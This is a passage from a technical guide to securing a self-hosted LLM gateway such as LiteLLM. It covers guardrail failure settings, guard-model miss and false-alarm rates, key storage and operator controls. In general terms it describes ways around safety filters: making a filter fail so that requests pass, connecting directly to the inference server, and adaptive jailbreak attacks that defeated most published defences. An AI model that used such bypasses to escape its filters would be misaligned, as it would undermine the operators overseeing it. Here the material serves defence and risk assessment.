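The filter itself can fail, for example by timing out. In LiteLLM's guardrail pipelines, such a failure normally produces an error and stops the request. Since April 2026, operators have been able to choose a setting that logs the failure and lets the request through. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* recommends this setting for guardrails where availability matters more than enforcement.

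Letting requests through when a filter fails is reasonable for a filter that checks politeness. It is a poor choice for one that guards an agent's tools or looks for customers' data, because anyone who can make the filter fail can bypass it. A very long message might be enough. An operator that lets requests through needs an alert on the logged failures, since otherwise the filter could be broken for a month without users noticing.

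The same release lets teams choose which available guardrails apply to their own traffic. Operators should presumably set the essential ones for the whole gateway so that teams can't leave them out.

Some guardrails, such as Google's Model Armor, are outside services. An operator that sends prompts to one no longer keeps those prompts inside the company, even if it hosts the model itself. An operator that chose self-hosting for privacy needs a guard model that runs on its own machines.

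Anyone who can connect directly to the inference server bypasses all of these filters. This can happen through a forgotten test server or an application with the inference server's address in its settings. The gateway's filters therefore depend on the private network described above to block direct connections.

### How often guard models fail

Guard models sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block harmless ones. Some of the best published results come from Anthropic, which built filters to block requests for help with weapons such as dangerous chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested these filters with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by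 about 24%. The successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed much less computation.

Most operators' guardrails will probably perform worse than Anthropic's filters. Those filters cover a narrow subject and a model that Anthropic has inside knowledge of, whereas an operator's guardrail may have to recognise every kind of misuse in several languages.

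Published miss rates also tend to come from attacks that were fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including several guard models. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. A vendor's low miss rate is therefore best read as the rate for attackers who don't adapt.

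Even a small false-alarm rate matters when misuse is rare. Suppose a company's staff send 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter performs as well as Anthropic's first version. It would block about 96 harmful requests and about 380 harmless ones, so only one in five blocked requests would be harmful. At the successor's false-alarm rate of 0.05%, and with the same miss rate, the filter would block about 50 harmless requests, and two in three blocked requests would be harmful. These figures treat the added refusals as the false-alarm rate, which is only approximately right.

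Someone has to review what the filters block, or staff will learn to work around them, perhaps by running their own model without the company's knowledge. Filters work well against careless mistakes, such as pasting a customer list into a chat, but they should not be the only thing that stops an agent from deleting a database. Removing the agent's permission to delete it is far more reliable. LiteLLM can limit which tools on a tool server each team or key can use.

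### Where to keep the keys

A self-hosted gateway concentrates provider keys in one program. An organisation could instead give each application its own provider keys, or pay a vendor to run the gateway.

Events in 2026 showed the danger of concentration. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* observes that a gateway meant to protect against providers' failures can itself be breached. The newsletter still recommends gateways, because they let an application switch providers when one fails. It notes that Anthropic had a half-hour incident on 25 October that affected five of its models at once, so falling back from one Claude model to another on the same API would not have helped.

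Storing keys in separate applications instead of in one gateway means each theft exposes less, but thefts happen more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 40 applications, each with an independent 2% chance of leaking its key in a given year. The company should expect 0.8 leaks a year, and the chance of at least one is about 55%.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
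| Separate provider keys, each capped at $500 by the provider | 0.8 × $500 = $400 |
| Separate provider keys that share an account limit of $20,000 | 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000 |
| Virtual keys capped at $500, and a 2% chance that the whole gateway falls, costing $60,000 | $400 + $1,200 = $1,600 |

The gateway is much better than separate keys without individual caps from the provider, but worse than keys with them. The result is sensitive to the 2% assumed for the gateway. Given two malicious releases and the April flaw in one year, an operator who exposes the gateway and updates automatically might reasonably use 30% instead, which would raise the expected loss to $18,400. The example also leaves out the value of logged conversations.

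Separate keys suit an organisation with two or three applications, especially if they all use one cloud company's models and can log in with a cloud role, because then there is no long-lived provider key to steal. With 40 applications and three providers, the organisation could have 120 keys to track and revoke, and it would have no single log of who used what.

A managed gateway suits an organisation that can't promise to install an urgent fix within a day. LiteLLM says it repaired its hosted service before it disclosed the Host-header flaw. But the vendor holds the provider keys and can usually read the prompts, and a break-in at the vendor, like the one at LiteLLM in October, could expose many customers at once. A managed gateway is also a poor fit for a self-hosted model, because the organisation has to make the model reachable from outside and send private text through another company.

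An organisation can also switch to different gateway software. Hurier, in *LiteLLM is the known option. agentgateway is the open one*, compared LiteLLM with an open-source rival for a customer in 2026 and found that most of the controls a larger organisation needs next require a paid LiteLLM licence. That is a good reason to compare prices and features before committing. The number of published flaws is a weaker reason to switch, since researchers have studied LiteLLM closely this year and may have looked much less at a newer project. Organisations that already run a general API gateway such as Kong or Apigee may do best to extend it, because their staff know how to patch it.

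Most large operators will still want their own gateway, and they can avoid concentrating keys and logs in one place by running two or more. A gateway for public-facing applications can hold one set of provider keys with low limits, while another, on a private network, serves internal documents and self-hosted models. An attacker who breaks into the public gateway gets neither the other keys nor the internal logs. Each extra gateway also needs patching, so this helps only if the operator can upgrade all of them under the same rule.

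### Which of the developer's controls an operator can replace

Within its own organisation, an operator can restore most of the control that a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Virtual keys serve as customer accounts, and logs allow monitoring as long as someone reads them. The operator can also limit or suspend any caller, and can withdraw a model from every application at once by removing it from the gateway.

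These controls work only if the operator is willing to enforce them. That can be harder for an operator than for a provider's abuse team, which has no stake in any one customer's project, because the operator may have to suspend its own best engineers. The controls also cover only requests that go through the gateway. An employee who runs a small model on a laptop needs no virtual key and leaves no log on the gateway, and the company would have to manage the laptop itself to prevent this.

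An organisation's precautions protect its own staff, customers and data, and reduce the number of open servers and stolen keys that criminals can use. The organisation cannot affect what others do with the same weights.

An operator that fine-tunes a model must protect its weights from theft, as the original developer does, but on a smaller scale. The new weights may contain details from the contracts or source code used in training, and if someone copies them, cancelling access keys won't undo the theft. The operator should store the weights as carefully as the training documents, and should not give the inference server's cloud role access to any other model's files.
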